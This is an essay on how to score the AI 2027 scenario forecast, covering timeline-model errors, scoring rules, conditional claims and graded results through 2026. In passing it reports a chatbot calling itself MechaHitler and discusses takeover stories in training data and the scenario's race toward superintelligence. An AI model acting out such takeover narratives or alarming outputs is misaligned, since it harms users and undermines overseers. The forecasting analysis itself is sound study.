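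Kokotajlo agrees with Marcus that the exact story has a tiny probability. The team did offer some alternative by writing two endings. But Marcus is right about the more important omission, because neither ending helps a reader judge how likely AI progress is to stall in 2026.

The team hoped that other people would fill this gap, and held a contest for alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they received about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. They had more success provoking critics into publishing their own predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt says he thought the scenario was way off and imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions first. He quotes Alexander as having hoped for this reaction.

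The pseudonymous writer titotal had a more technical complaint. As jasmi.news summarises it, errors in the team's model had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, each doubling of this length took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

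4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, even if AI can at first do only tasks that take a person a nanosecond. A curve like this could be a fair approximation for a year or two, but the choice would need good reasons. The original model gave it about 40% of the weight and treated the 10% as certain.

Most of the story's dates did not come from the model, though a reader who saw the two together might assume they did. Lifland told Filan that the team had put its early forecasts of computing power more or less directly into the story. The work on timelines came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That belief is reasonable as a general judgement. But if the date rested on judgement all along,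 the model's existence shouldn't have made anyone much more confident in the date.

According to jasmi.news, Saffron Huang and another critic argue that *AI 2027* hides how much influence humans have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. They are partly right, because the reader sees only one decision go both ways, and a small committee of officials and executives makes it. The team's statement that it isn't recommending anything doesn't answer the objection, which is about what readers come to believe is possible. *AI 2040* answers it better, because two governments change what happens in that story.

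Sun doubts many of the team's predictions but likes the format. She thinks putting dates on predictions takes courage, because people will mock the team for whatever it gets wrong.

### Warnings that change what happens

*AI 2027* could affect the events it describes, as a published emissions forecast can. AI companies might use it in pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. They might also cite the race with China to justify taking less care over safety. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this criticism keeps him up at night a bit. But he thinks the companies would find other justifications if the scenario didn't exist, and that people can't avoid a danger they haven't heard of. He compares himself to a passenger on a bus heading for a cliff, who would feel silly keeping quiet for fear that the driver would speed up.

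He is much less worried that AI systems will read stories about AI takeovers during training and learn to imitate them. He compares a company whose safety depended on removing such stories to someone building a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The builder should take out the raccoons, but nobody should get on that rocket. The analogy shows that the company would be badly at fault, but not that the story would be harmless.

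Kokotajlo hopes for the opposite effect, that people will read the warning and avoid the disaster, which would make the prediction wrong. The warning could work, since the scenario has had powerful readers. Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, according to the Irish Examiner.

It may even be impossible to give an accurate probability. Suppose governments will act only if forecasters put the chance of a disaster above 50%, and that the chance is 20% if they act and 70% if they don't. Then any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast makes it 70%, so no forecast is accurate. Forecasters can avoid the problem, as they can for emissions, by giving conditional probabilities: 70% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act. The two endings of *AI 2027* are a rough attempt at this, but without the probabilities.

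The possibility of a successful warning also gives forecasters an excuse, much like the ones Tetlock's experts used. Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that people listened. For that claim to be more than an excuse, the team would have to say in advance which predictions a warning could change and how. If an AI company tightened its security after reading about the theft of OpenBrain's model, and then caught a spy, AI 2027 might deserve some credit for the theft that didn't happen. But it can hardly have changed how coding agents scored on a public test in mid-2025, a few months after it came out. Similarly, if American and Chinese companies race each other partly because they have all read that the others will, the race is weaker evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors foresaw it.

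## How can a best-guess story be scored?

Anyone scoring *AI 2027* first has to decide whether to score the plot as a whole, the year in the title, the numbers in the text, or the probabilities that Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave elsewhere. The same events can make them look like good or bad forecasters depending on this choice, so it's best to choose before the results come in.

### Marking the whole story

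Suppose a story contains ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten come true is about 11%. A scorer who accepts only a fully correct story will therefore call this one false about 89% of the time, even if its author judged every chance perfectly.

This mark also does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If each of a second author's ten claims has a 60% chance of being true, the marker will call that story false more than 99% of the time, so both authors will probably fail. Counting correct claims separates them better, since the first author gets eight right on average and the second gets six.

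A third author can beat both by making fewer claims. If she makes only three, each with an 80% chance, her whole story comes true 51% of the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes this as a tradeoff, because vague statements are more likely to be true but he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely. All-or-nothing scoring would push authors towards vagueness.

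### Claims that depend on each other

The claims in a story are rarely independent. In *AI 2027*, AI systems that can automate coding accelerate AI research. This makes the systems more capable, and governments become more interested in them as a result. If the first of these happens, the others become more likely.

Take the ten claims again, and suppose that they all depend on whether AI progress is fast. There is an 80% chance that it is. Each claim then has a 95% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it's slow, which still makes 80% overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the chance that all ten come true is now

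0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.2¹⁰ = 48%.

The table shows how much the answer can vary when every claim has an 80% chance.

| How the ten claims are related | Chance that all ten come true |
|---|---|
| Exactly two of them must fail | 0% |
| Independent | 11% |
| All depend on fast progress, as above | 48% |
| All come true together or fail together | 80% |

The average number of correct claims is eight in every row, so we can't work out a story's probability just from the probabilities of its parts. We also need to know how the parts are connected.

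Dependence also affects how we should read a count of correct claims. In the fast-progress example, the author gets 9.5 claims right on average if progress is fast and two if it's slow. Eight claims that are wrong because progress was slow amount to one large mistake, and nine correct claims may come from one good guess.

Forecasters can go badly wrong by ignoring these connections. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, points out that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so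 his estimated chance of passing the fifth should go up.

NECSI's *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking* also criticises the assumption that the stages were independent, and notes that the other candidates faced difficulties too. If sixteen candidates each had to win six coin tosses, their chances of winning the nomination would add up to only 25%, although somebody has to win it.

Yudkowsky also objects to this kind of calculation because there may be ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages. He adds that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages. Someone could divide *AI 2027* into twenty steps, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that the story has a 0.08% chance of happening. Even if that figure were right for the story, it would be weak evidence about whether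 AI will soon automate AI research, which could happen without a theft, a whistleblower or a company much like OpenBrain.

Multiplying is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as a bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps, and that he couldn't think of a likely alternative route. But it's hard to properly imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, especially when the list has some thirty steps.

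### The likeliest story may be too calm

Lifland's example of a 3% monthly chance that something crazy happens shows another problem. There are 33 months from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025 to the end of December 2027. If the months are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a major shock is 0.97³³, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one.

| Major shocks in 33 months | Chance |
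|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| Exactly one | 37.4% |
| Two or more | 26.0% |

The best bet on the number of shocks is one, by a small margin, but the best bet on the exact sequence of months is no shocks. The 37.4% chance of exactly one shock is split evenly among 33 sequences, one for each month in which the shock could come, so each has a chance of only 1.1%. The sequence with no shocks is 32 times as likely as any of them.

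An author who writes the single most likely story will therefore probably make the period look too calm, as with Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection. Adding one shock would make the story more typical, but she would have to say when it happens and what it is. If there were ten equally likely kinds of shock, she would have about a 0.1% chance of getting both the month and the kind right.

How we should score her depends on which of these she was trying to do. If she chose the shock as an illustration, it would be unfair to mark her down because the actual shock was a war in June rather than a bank failure in March. It would be fairer to ask her beforehand how many major shocks she expects, what counts as major, and who decides.

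She could also publish many stories. In each one, she would decide at random whether a shock happened each month, with a 3% chance, and write the story to match. About 63 out of 100 stories would contain a shock. Readers could then see how likely a shock was without taking any one story too seriously, but few of them would read a hundred versions of *AI 2027*.

### Choosing which year to mark

Here is an invented forecast, made in 2025, for the arrival of an AI system that can do all of an AI company's research:

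| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 11% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

Suppose an author's forecast for the arrival of an AI system has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. She sets her story in 2027 and mentions the median in a footnote. If the system arrives in 2029, her story is wrong by two years and her median is exactly right. If it arrives in 2027, the reverse is true, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

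The statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains which single number a forecaster should name under different scoring rules. For the invented forecast, his results give these answers:

| How the marker scores a date | What the author should name | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty point unless the year is exactly right | The mode | 2027 |
| One penalty point for each year of error | The median | 2029 |
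| The square of the error in years | The mean | Depends on what "later or never" means |

The mean is the average of the possible years, weighted by their chances. If we count every late arrival as 2035, the mean falls between 2030 and 2031. If we count them as 2045, it moves to 2034. If the system may never arrive, there is no sensible mean. The median stays at 2029 in all of these cases, so it's a better summary for technologies that might never arrive.

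Gneiting uses a simulation of three people forecasting a volatile asset price to show that the wrong scoring rule can rank people who know nothing about the market above someone who understands it perfectly. A statistician knows how the computer generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician wins easily on squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beats her on absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97, because she was forecasting the mean and absolute error is the right test for the median. The optimist wins if the scorer divides each error by the forecast.

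Gneiting concludes that forecasters should either know the scoring rule beforehand or be asked for a specific quantity, such as the median. He quotes an earlier paper's complaint that forecasters often have to give their "best prediction" without anyone defining "best". "Best guess" is just as unclear, and Lifland said the *AI 2027* team never worked out exactly what it was aiming for. A defender who can choose the rule afterwards will judge the story by whether the year matches exactly if the event comes in 2027, and by the distance from the median if it comes in 2029.

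A marker might try to be lenient by accepting a year either side. But this changes the best answer again:

- 2027 is close enough if the system arrives between 2026 and 2028, which has a 44% chance.
- 2028 is close enough if it arrives between 2027 and 2029, which has a 47% chance.
- 2029 is close enough if it arrives between 2028 and 2030, which has a 35% chance.

Under this rule, the author should set her story in 2028, which is neither her mode nor her median.

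The mode also depends on how we divide up time. If the options are each year from 2026 to 2030 and "after 2030", the most likely answer for when the system will arrive is "after 2030". The problem is worse for exact dates. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions* (2021) cites a 2014 proof that no scoring formula can make the mode the best answer for every continuous distribution. A scorer can get close by accepting answers within a small margin of error, and closer by shrinking that margin, but has to choose its size.

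Some margins of error are very wide. Gneiting describes a proposal for scoring survival predictions that counts a prediction of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient dies between one and four months later. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. With the same factor of two, any arrival date between March 2026 and early 2029 would count as a success.

### Taking the story as a certainty

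A probability with a deadline avoids the argument over which year to score. Suppose three people read the author's story in 2025. The first takes it to mean that the system will certainly arrive by the end of 2027. The second gives this a 40% chance, and the third gives it 10%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| What the reader forecast | Score if it doesn't arrive by the deadline | Score if it does | Average score if the true chance is 28% |
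|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

If the system hasn't arrived by the deadline, the first reader gets the worst possible score, the second does fairly well and the third does almost perfectly. If it has arrived, the order is reversed, and the first reader, who treated the story as certain, gets a perfect score. That one result isn't enough to show that she is the best forecaster of the three.

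The last column is more useful because it shows how the readers would do on average over many such questions. If the true chance is 28%, as in the invented forecast, the first reader does much worse than the other two, who score almost the same. She would do better than the second reader only if the true chance were above 70%. The third reader does better than the second if the true chance is below 25%.

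The author herself should get the 1.00 only if she claimed to be certain. She gave the event a 28% chance, so her score is 0.08 if it doesn't happen and 0.52 if it does. If she had published only the story, we would have no probability to score, and her critics would probably give her the 1.00 while her admirers would give her a 0.16 at worst.

### Scoring the published probabilities

The most direct solution is to ignore the plot and score the probabilities that the author published beside it. It's better to score the whole forecast than the probability for one deadline. At the end of each year from 2026 to 2030, the scorer checks whether the system has arrived and calculates the Brier score for the author's probability that it would arrive by then. The final score is the average of the five yearly scores.

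| Forecast | Arrives in 2027 | Arrives in 2029 | Not by 2030 | Average the author should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's full forecast | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "It will arrive in 2027" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| "It will arrive in 2029" | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Either confident forecast can get a perfect score, but the author should expect to score best by publishing her full forecast. This method gives partial credit for being close, and it lets us start scoring before the system arrives.

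The main weakness of scoring only the stated probabilities is that it may leave out most of the story. An author can attach cautious probabilities to a dramatic plot and score well, while most readers remember the plot. Many events in *AI 2027* have no stated probability. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were three years apart, so anyone who wants a single score for the team has to choose one or combine them.

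Other people can supply some of the missing probabilities. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions based on the scenario's milestones, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The answers show how likely other forecasters thought these milestones were, but not how likely Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought they were. The scores also go to the people who answered.

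### Measuring how far off each number was

Many claims in *AI 2027* are numbers, such as a test score or a company's revenue. A scorer can measure how far each one is from the real figure. For example, a revenue forecast of $18 billion is off by $2 billion if the real figure is $20 billion, and marking it simply false would hide how close it was.

Scoring a best-guess story is difficult because the distance between a prediction and the outcome can be measured in several ways. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. That is only about 12% below the predicted score, but the score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, which is about a fifth of the predicted progress.

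For quantities that grow by multiplying, ratios are usually a fairer way to score forecasts than differences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster in a survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, or a factor of 1.9. If it had been too high by the same factor, revenue would have been $8.4 billion and the error $7.6 billion. Scoring by the dollar difference therefore counts the same proportional error as nearly twice as bad when revenue grows faster than expected.

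Measuring progress can also give a strange result when the starting point was wrong. Suppose an author thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts this will rise to 1.7 within a year. A later study finds the real figure was 1.1 at the start and is now 1.4. Progress was a quarter of what she predicted (0.1 out of 0.4) if we measure from her starting point, but three quarters (0.3 out of 0.4) if we measure from the corrected one.

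Something similar happened when the *AI 2027* team graded its forecast of how much AI would speed up research, and gave it 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the speed-up's level, and much less because of how quickly it was rising. He said he hadn't been sure how best to handle this. A score based on the level and a score based on the rate of increase are both informative, but they measure different errors.

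Finally, someone has to combine the separate distances. The team converted each one to a pace relative to the scenario, which made measures as different as revenue and test scores comparable. But seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gave 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging within each category first gave between 58% and 66%. The team preferred the second method because it considers AI's abilities a better guide to progress than computing power. This seems reasonable, and the team can't have chosen the method to make its predictions look more accurate, since it gave the lower figure. Still, a less scrupulous author could pick whichever average looked best, so it would be safer to publish the weights along with the story.

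### Scoring a claim only if its condition holds

The later claims in a story often apply only if the earlier ones have come true. *AI 2027* says that AI becomes better than the best humans at every mental task about a year after it automates coding. If nobody has automated coding by the end of 2027, we can't yet judge that forecast of what happens next. It's fairer to count the delay once and leave the second claim unscored.

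Suppose an author gives a 40% chance that a superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027 and, if one does, a 70% chance that superintelligence follows within a year. A critic gives 10% and 30% for the same two forecasts.

| What happens | Author's Brier scores | Critic's Brier scores |
|---|---|---|
| No superhuman coder by the deadline | 0.16, second claim unmarked | 0.01, second claim unmarked |
| Superhuman coder, and superintelligence follows within a year | 0.36 and 0.09 | 0.81 and 0.49 |
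| Superhuman coder, but superintelligence doesn't follow within a year | 0.36 and 0.49 | 0.81 and 0.09 |

In the last row, the author forecast the first event better than the critic did, but was worse at forecasting what it would lead to. A single score for the whole story would hide this difference.

Tetlock's experts often excused wrong forecasts by saying that their conditions hadn't been met. This defence is more respectable for a best-guess story, because the author stated the condition beforehand and must still be scored on the prediction that it would hold.

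This method suits *AI 2027* quite well, since AI Futures Project trusts some parts of the story more than others. It starts its war games in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. It chose that point as the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments start to consider extreme moves, and different groups of players have reached very different endings. A scorer could treat the claims up to April 2027 as ordinary forecasts and the later ones as forecasts of what would follow if that situation arises.

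The most interesting claims may then never be scored. The author in the example gives her second claim a 60% chance of going unscored. If a later claim also depended on three more events, each with a 50% chance, it would have only a 5% chance of being scored (0.4 × 0.5³). An author could avoid criticism by attaching an unlikely condition to every claim.

She can partly solve this by also saying what she expects if the condition *doesn't* hold. One of her two forecasts can then be scored whichever way the condition turns out. Forecasters in Metaculus' 14-month *Conditional Cup* (2023) had to do this for about 60 questions, giving one probability for each branch. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied branching questions to the risks of AI in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change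 the participants' views on those risks. A set of questions like this is less fun to read than a story, but it covers more possible futures.

Conditions also need careful wording. An AI company might have a superhuman coder and keep it secret, or claim to have one that fails at some of its best engineer's tasks. And if a superhuman coder arrives in 2030, it's unclear which later claims still apply. The claim that superintelligence follows within a year could apply whatever the date, but the one that China is only a few months behind could not, because a great deal could change in three years.

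### Comparing the story with a rival

We can't tell whether a forecast was good without knowing how hard the question was. Predicting next year's revenue to within 20% would be impressive for a new AI company and poor for a water company. We can allow for difficulty by comparing the forecast with another one made at about the same time.

Here are some invented forecasts for the end of 2027. The last column shows how much more probable the story's author considered the outcome than her rival did.

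| Event | Story's author | Rival | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's revenue passes $100 billion | 80% | 50% | Yes | 1.6 |
| An AI system makes a major mathematical discovery | 50% | 20% | Yes | 2.5 |
| A government takes over an AI company | 30% | 5% | No | 0.74 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2.9. If the events are independent, a reader who began by trusting both forecasters equally should now favour the author by about three to one, even though she gave one dramatic event far too high a chance. If the events depend on each other, each probability should take the earlier outcomes into account, as with Trump's six stages, or the reader will count the same success twice.

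The *AI 2027* team tried to encourage this kind of comparison. AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast. It also invited people who disagreed to bet. A bet is a simple way to score two forecasts against each other. If one person gives an event a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, the first can bet £25 that it will happen against the other's £75 that it won't. Each expects to gain £15, going by their own estimate. But somebody who thinks that superintelligence will kill everyone or make money worthless has little reason to bet that it's coming soon, because the winnings would be of little use to her.

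A rival forecast also has to make claims that someone can check. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". An opposing forecast with the same deadline is useful, but reasonable people could look at the same events and disagree about whether he was right.

The survey that Epoch AI describes offers a more precise comparison. It collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025, including these:

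| | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, soon updated to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, soon updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's forecasters, like the *AI 2027* team, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. This makes the team's mistake look more forgivable, but the two deadlines were about half a year apart and the forecasters weren't a cross-section of experts. Most of them came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They may have made the same mistake as the team because they had similar beliefs.

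Comparing a forecast with a trend line avoids relying on another forecaster's beliefs, but somebody still has to choose the trend. The simplest one assumes no change. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have predicted 72% for mid-2025 and missed by only 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5. On revenue, it would have been far too low. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling an updated figure for revenue at the end of 2024 would have given only $19.2 billion. We can make almost any forecaster look bad by choosing a different trend for each question after seeing the result.

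Comparison also works only where the rivals disagree. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI's likely explanation is that some people think advanced AI is decades away because they see high test scores as weaker evidence that it is close, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects it to take decades, differ in this way. Scoring their predictions of next year's test results would do little to settle their argument, so they would need to predict something else they disagree about, such as whether AI systems will run a long research project without help.

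## How has AI 2027 fared under each standard?

So far, AI has progressed more slowly than in *AI 2027* but faster than most other forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario for AI Futures Project in February 2026. They concluded from 15 numerical predictions for 2025 that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the rest of the text for 2025 was on schedule.

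They express each numerical result as a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, AI company valuations in the scenario reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, about six months after publication, so the pace multiplier is roughly a third.

Other predictions did much better or worse than the average:

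- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Length of tasks.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a coding task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length grew at 1.04 times the expected pace.
- **Computing power.** Growth was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The team's best guess is that no leading company has made one much bigger than the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before *AI 2027* came out, but companies reveal so little that the team is very unsure.
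- **Fixing software faults and speeding up AI research.** As described earlier, both made less than a fifth of the predicted progress.

The 65% is an average across categories. The median pace of the individual predictions was 84%.

In July 2026 the team added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August, in its newest published grading, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them. The August list left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense when measuring the current pace, but leaving out SWE-bench, one of the scenario's worst misses, can raise the average even if AI progress hasn't sped up.

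### From a pace to a date

The team uses the scenario to revise its forecasts, in four steps:

1. Write a detailed account of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account or going in a different direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast.
4. Move your forecasts earlier or later to match.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to 51 months (33/0.65) after publication. The table shows the same calculation for several speeds.

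| Pace | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The team's dates at 65% are late 2027 and mid-2029. It later pushed them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in companies' computing power and staff to slow. The choice of average matters a lot, since using 90% instead of 65% brings superintelligence forward by 14 months.

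Shell's planners would recognise the first and third steps. Readers can treat each event in the story as a signpost, but because there is only one storyline up to October 2027, the events before then can't point towards a different future. Tetlock would recognise the numbers, the deadlines and the willingness to publish misses. The fourth step also makes the forecasters change their minds by a definite amount, which many of the experts he studied avoided doing.

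In practice the amount has been small. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding one month earlier to account for the scenario's pace. Other evidence has moved the team's dates much more. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the team's models before publication and expected slower progress. FutureSearch says Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted towards its more cautious view during 2025, then "snapped back" in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the task lengths METR measures were doubling faster.

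### What Tetlock would still ask for

A forecasting tournament would need a probability for each prediction, and *AI 2027* mostly doesn't give any, so it's hard to know whether 65% of the scenario's pace was a good result. The team's medians give a rough idea of what it expected. If AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the scenario, that is about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 would put it at about 39 months, and Lifland's median of 2031 at about 75. Those timelines imply about 70% and 36% of the scenario's pace. By this reckoning, events have moved about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

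But this assumes they expected the world to lag steadily behind the story. If they instead expected it to keep up at first and fall behind later, the 65% pace in the first year was slower than either of them thought likely. They could have settled this in April 2025 by publishing a range for the pace they expected.

Traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, supplied some of the missing probabilities. In March 2026 they gave the scenario's 2026 revenue figure a 70% chance, AI being able to do everything a computer science degree teaches 48%, and the Chinese Communist Party nationalising AI research only 9%. In the scenario, China begins to bring its AI companies together in mid-2026, and by August the team accepted that this had apparently not happened. The traders' doubts look sensible, but their estimates came almost a year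 after publication and aren't evidence of how confident Kokotajlo and his co-authors were.

A tournament would also use judges who hadn't made the forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded themselves, though they don't seem to have been lenient. Replying to a reader, AI Futures Project said it had arguably graded research speed "unfairly harshly", but it kept the low mark. It also stuck to its cutoff at the end of 2025, so models released early in 2026 didn't count.

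The lack of fixed resolution rules causes more trouble, because the result depends on which curve a judge uses. METR's task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the team's April 2025 model, which would make the forecast about right. But the graph that the team originally published contained an error, and task lengths grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, about a third slower than forecast. The team has been open about both figures, but a judge who had to score what readers saw in April 2025 would use the second.

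The same difficulty comes up in the prose. *AI 2027* says that coding agents in 2025 take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The team didn't think many people used them that way, but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because agents were working with less supervision. *AI 2027* also says that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind. The team now thinks the leading American companies are zero to two months apart. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog doubted that any company was in the lead, since different companies are ahead in different areas. Neither can settle the question without a definition of the lead.

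Writing a rule in advance doesn't always help. AI 2027 says that no incidents in 2025 are as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots told users to die or behaved alarmingly in other ways. A footnote limits this to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. Then a chatbot started calling itself MechaHitler, partly because of users' prompts and partly unprompted. The team called this a potential counterexample and left it unresolved.

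Scott Alexander is more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, "plus something like the fight over Fable" (an AI model). The claim about coding agents is fair, but almost any predicted dispute could be called "something like" a later one.

### A measurement or an excuse?

Some of Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts by saying that only the timing was wrong. The pace multiplier can look like a quantified version of the same defence.

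In some respects, the pace multiplier is a measurement. A pace of 0.65 matters because it implies new dates, which can also turn out wrong. The team also calculates the multiplier when the result is unflattering, and it would have had to bring its dates forward if the result had been above 1.

The calculation gives a date for any pace above zero, so it cannot show that the predicted path is wrong. If the world were moving at 0.3 times the scenario's speed, the calculation would put automated coding in early 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, and the team could report this as slow progress along the same path.

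The multiplier also assumes that events come in roughly the order the story gives them. If progress ran at two thirds of the story's speed, events would come later but in the same order. If they come well out of order, progress is probably following a different path. In *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-2 becomes very good at finding ways into computer systems in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Yet in 2025, AI was far behind the story's schedule at fixing ordinary software faults. The average of these results is little help in predicting when the next event in the story will happen.

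The forecast about research speed matters most for the later story. *AI 2027* gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year because AI makes AI research much faster. Revenue could stay on schedule without that speed-up. If the speed-up kept lagging far behind the forecast, the events of 2027 would take much longer than dividing by 0.65 suggests.

The team can reasonably reply that most of the low score comes from correcting its starting point. But this leaves us unsure how fast the speed-up is growing, and the team said in August that "pace" was a less natural way to describe this prediction than it was for the others.

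The third step of the method allows for events to diverge from the scenario, but the team didn't say how much divergence would count as failure. It could have named a pace below which it would abandon the story, or a date by which AI had to be speeding up research by some minimum amount. In February the team warned that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. That means events in the scenario's first 21 months can do little to refute its most important part.

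A few individual predictions have clearly gone badly. The team described the mid-2026 chapter on China as more of a miss, and called public concern about AI its biggest error, since the survey it had chosen showed no progress. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey question, because AI seemed to be much more on people's minds than a year earlier. That may be true, but it would have been better to choose another question before the results came in.

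A scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, an essay that also predicted AGI by 2027, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. After two years it rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader, who had a good deal of help from an AI model, admits that such scorecards favour concrete predictions over strategic ones that may matter more.

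### What outsiders counted

In April 2026 a reader in Hamburg who has no connection with the team published results from his *AI 2027 Tracker*. He had extracted 53 predictions from the scenario and given each a status:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

He counts the first three rows as successes, which makes 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%, or 27 out of 31. All three figures are correct, so critics and admirers can each cite one that supports their view.

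The tracker's main conclusion is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. This wording is slightly odd, since finding thousands of software flaws is itself a capability. The evidence better fits the simpler claim that AI became good at some things sooner than the scenario predicted and at others later.

The tracker is more independent than the team's own grading, but it is not fully independent. Its creator checks some of his verdicts against the team's, and he hopes to create a sense of urgency about AI safety. AI agents gather the evidence and draft the updates, which he approves. His pages include counterevidence and list what would change each status, which makes it easier to disagree with him.

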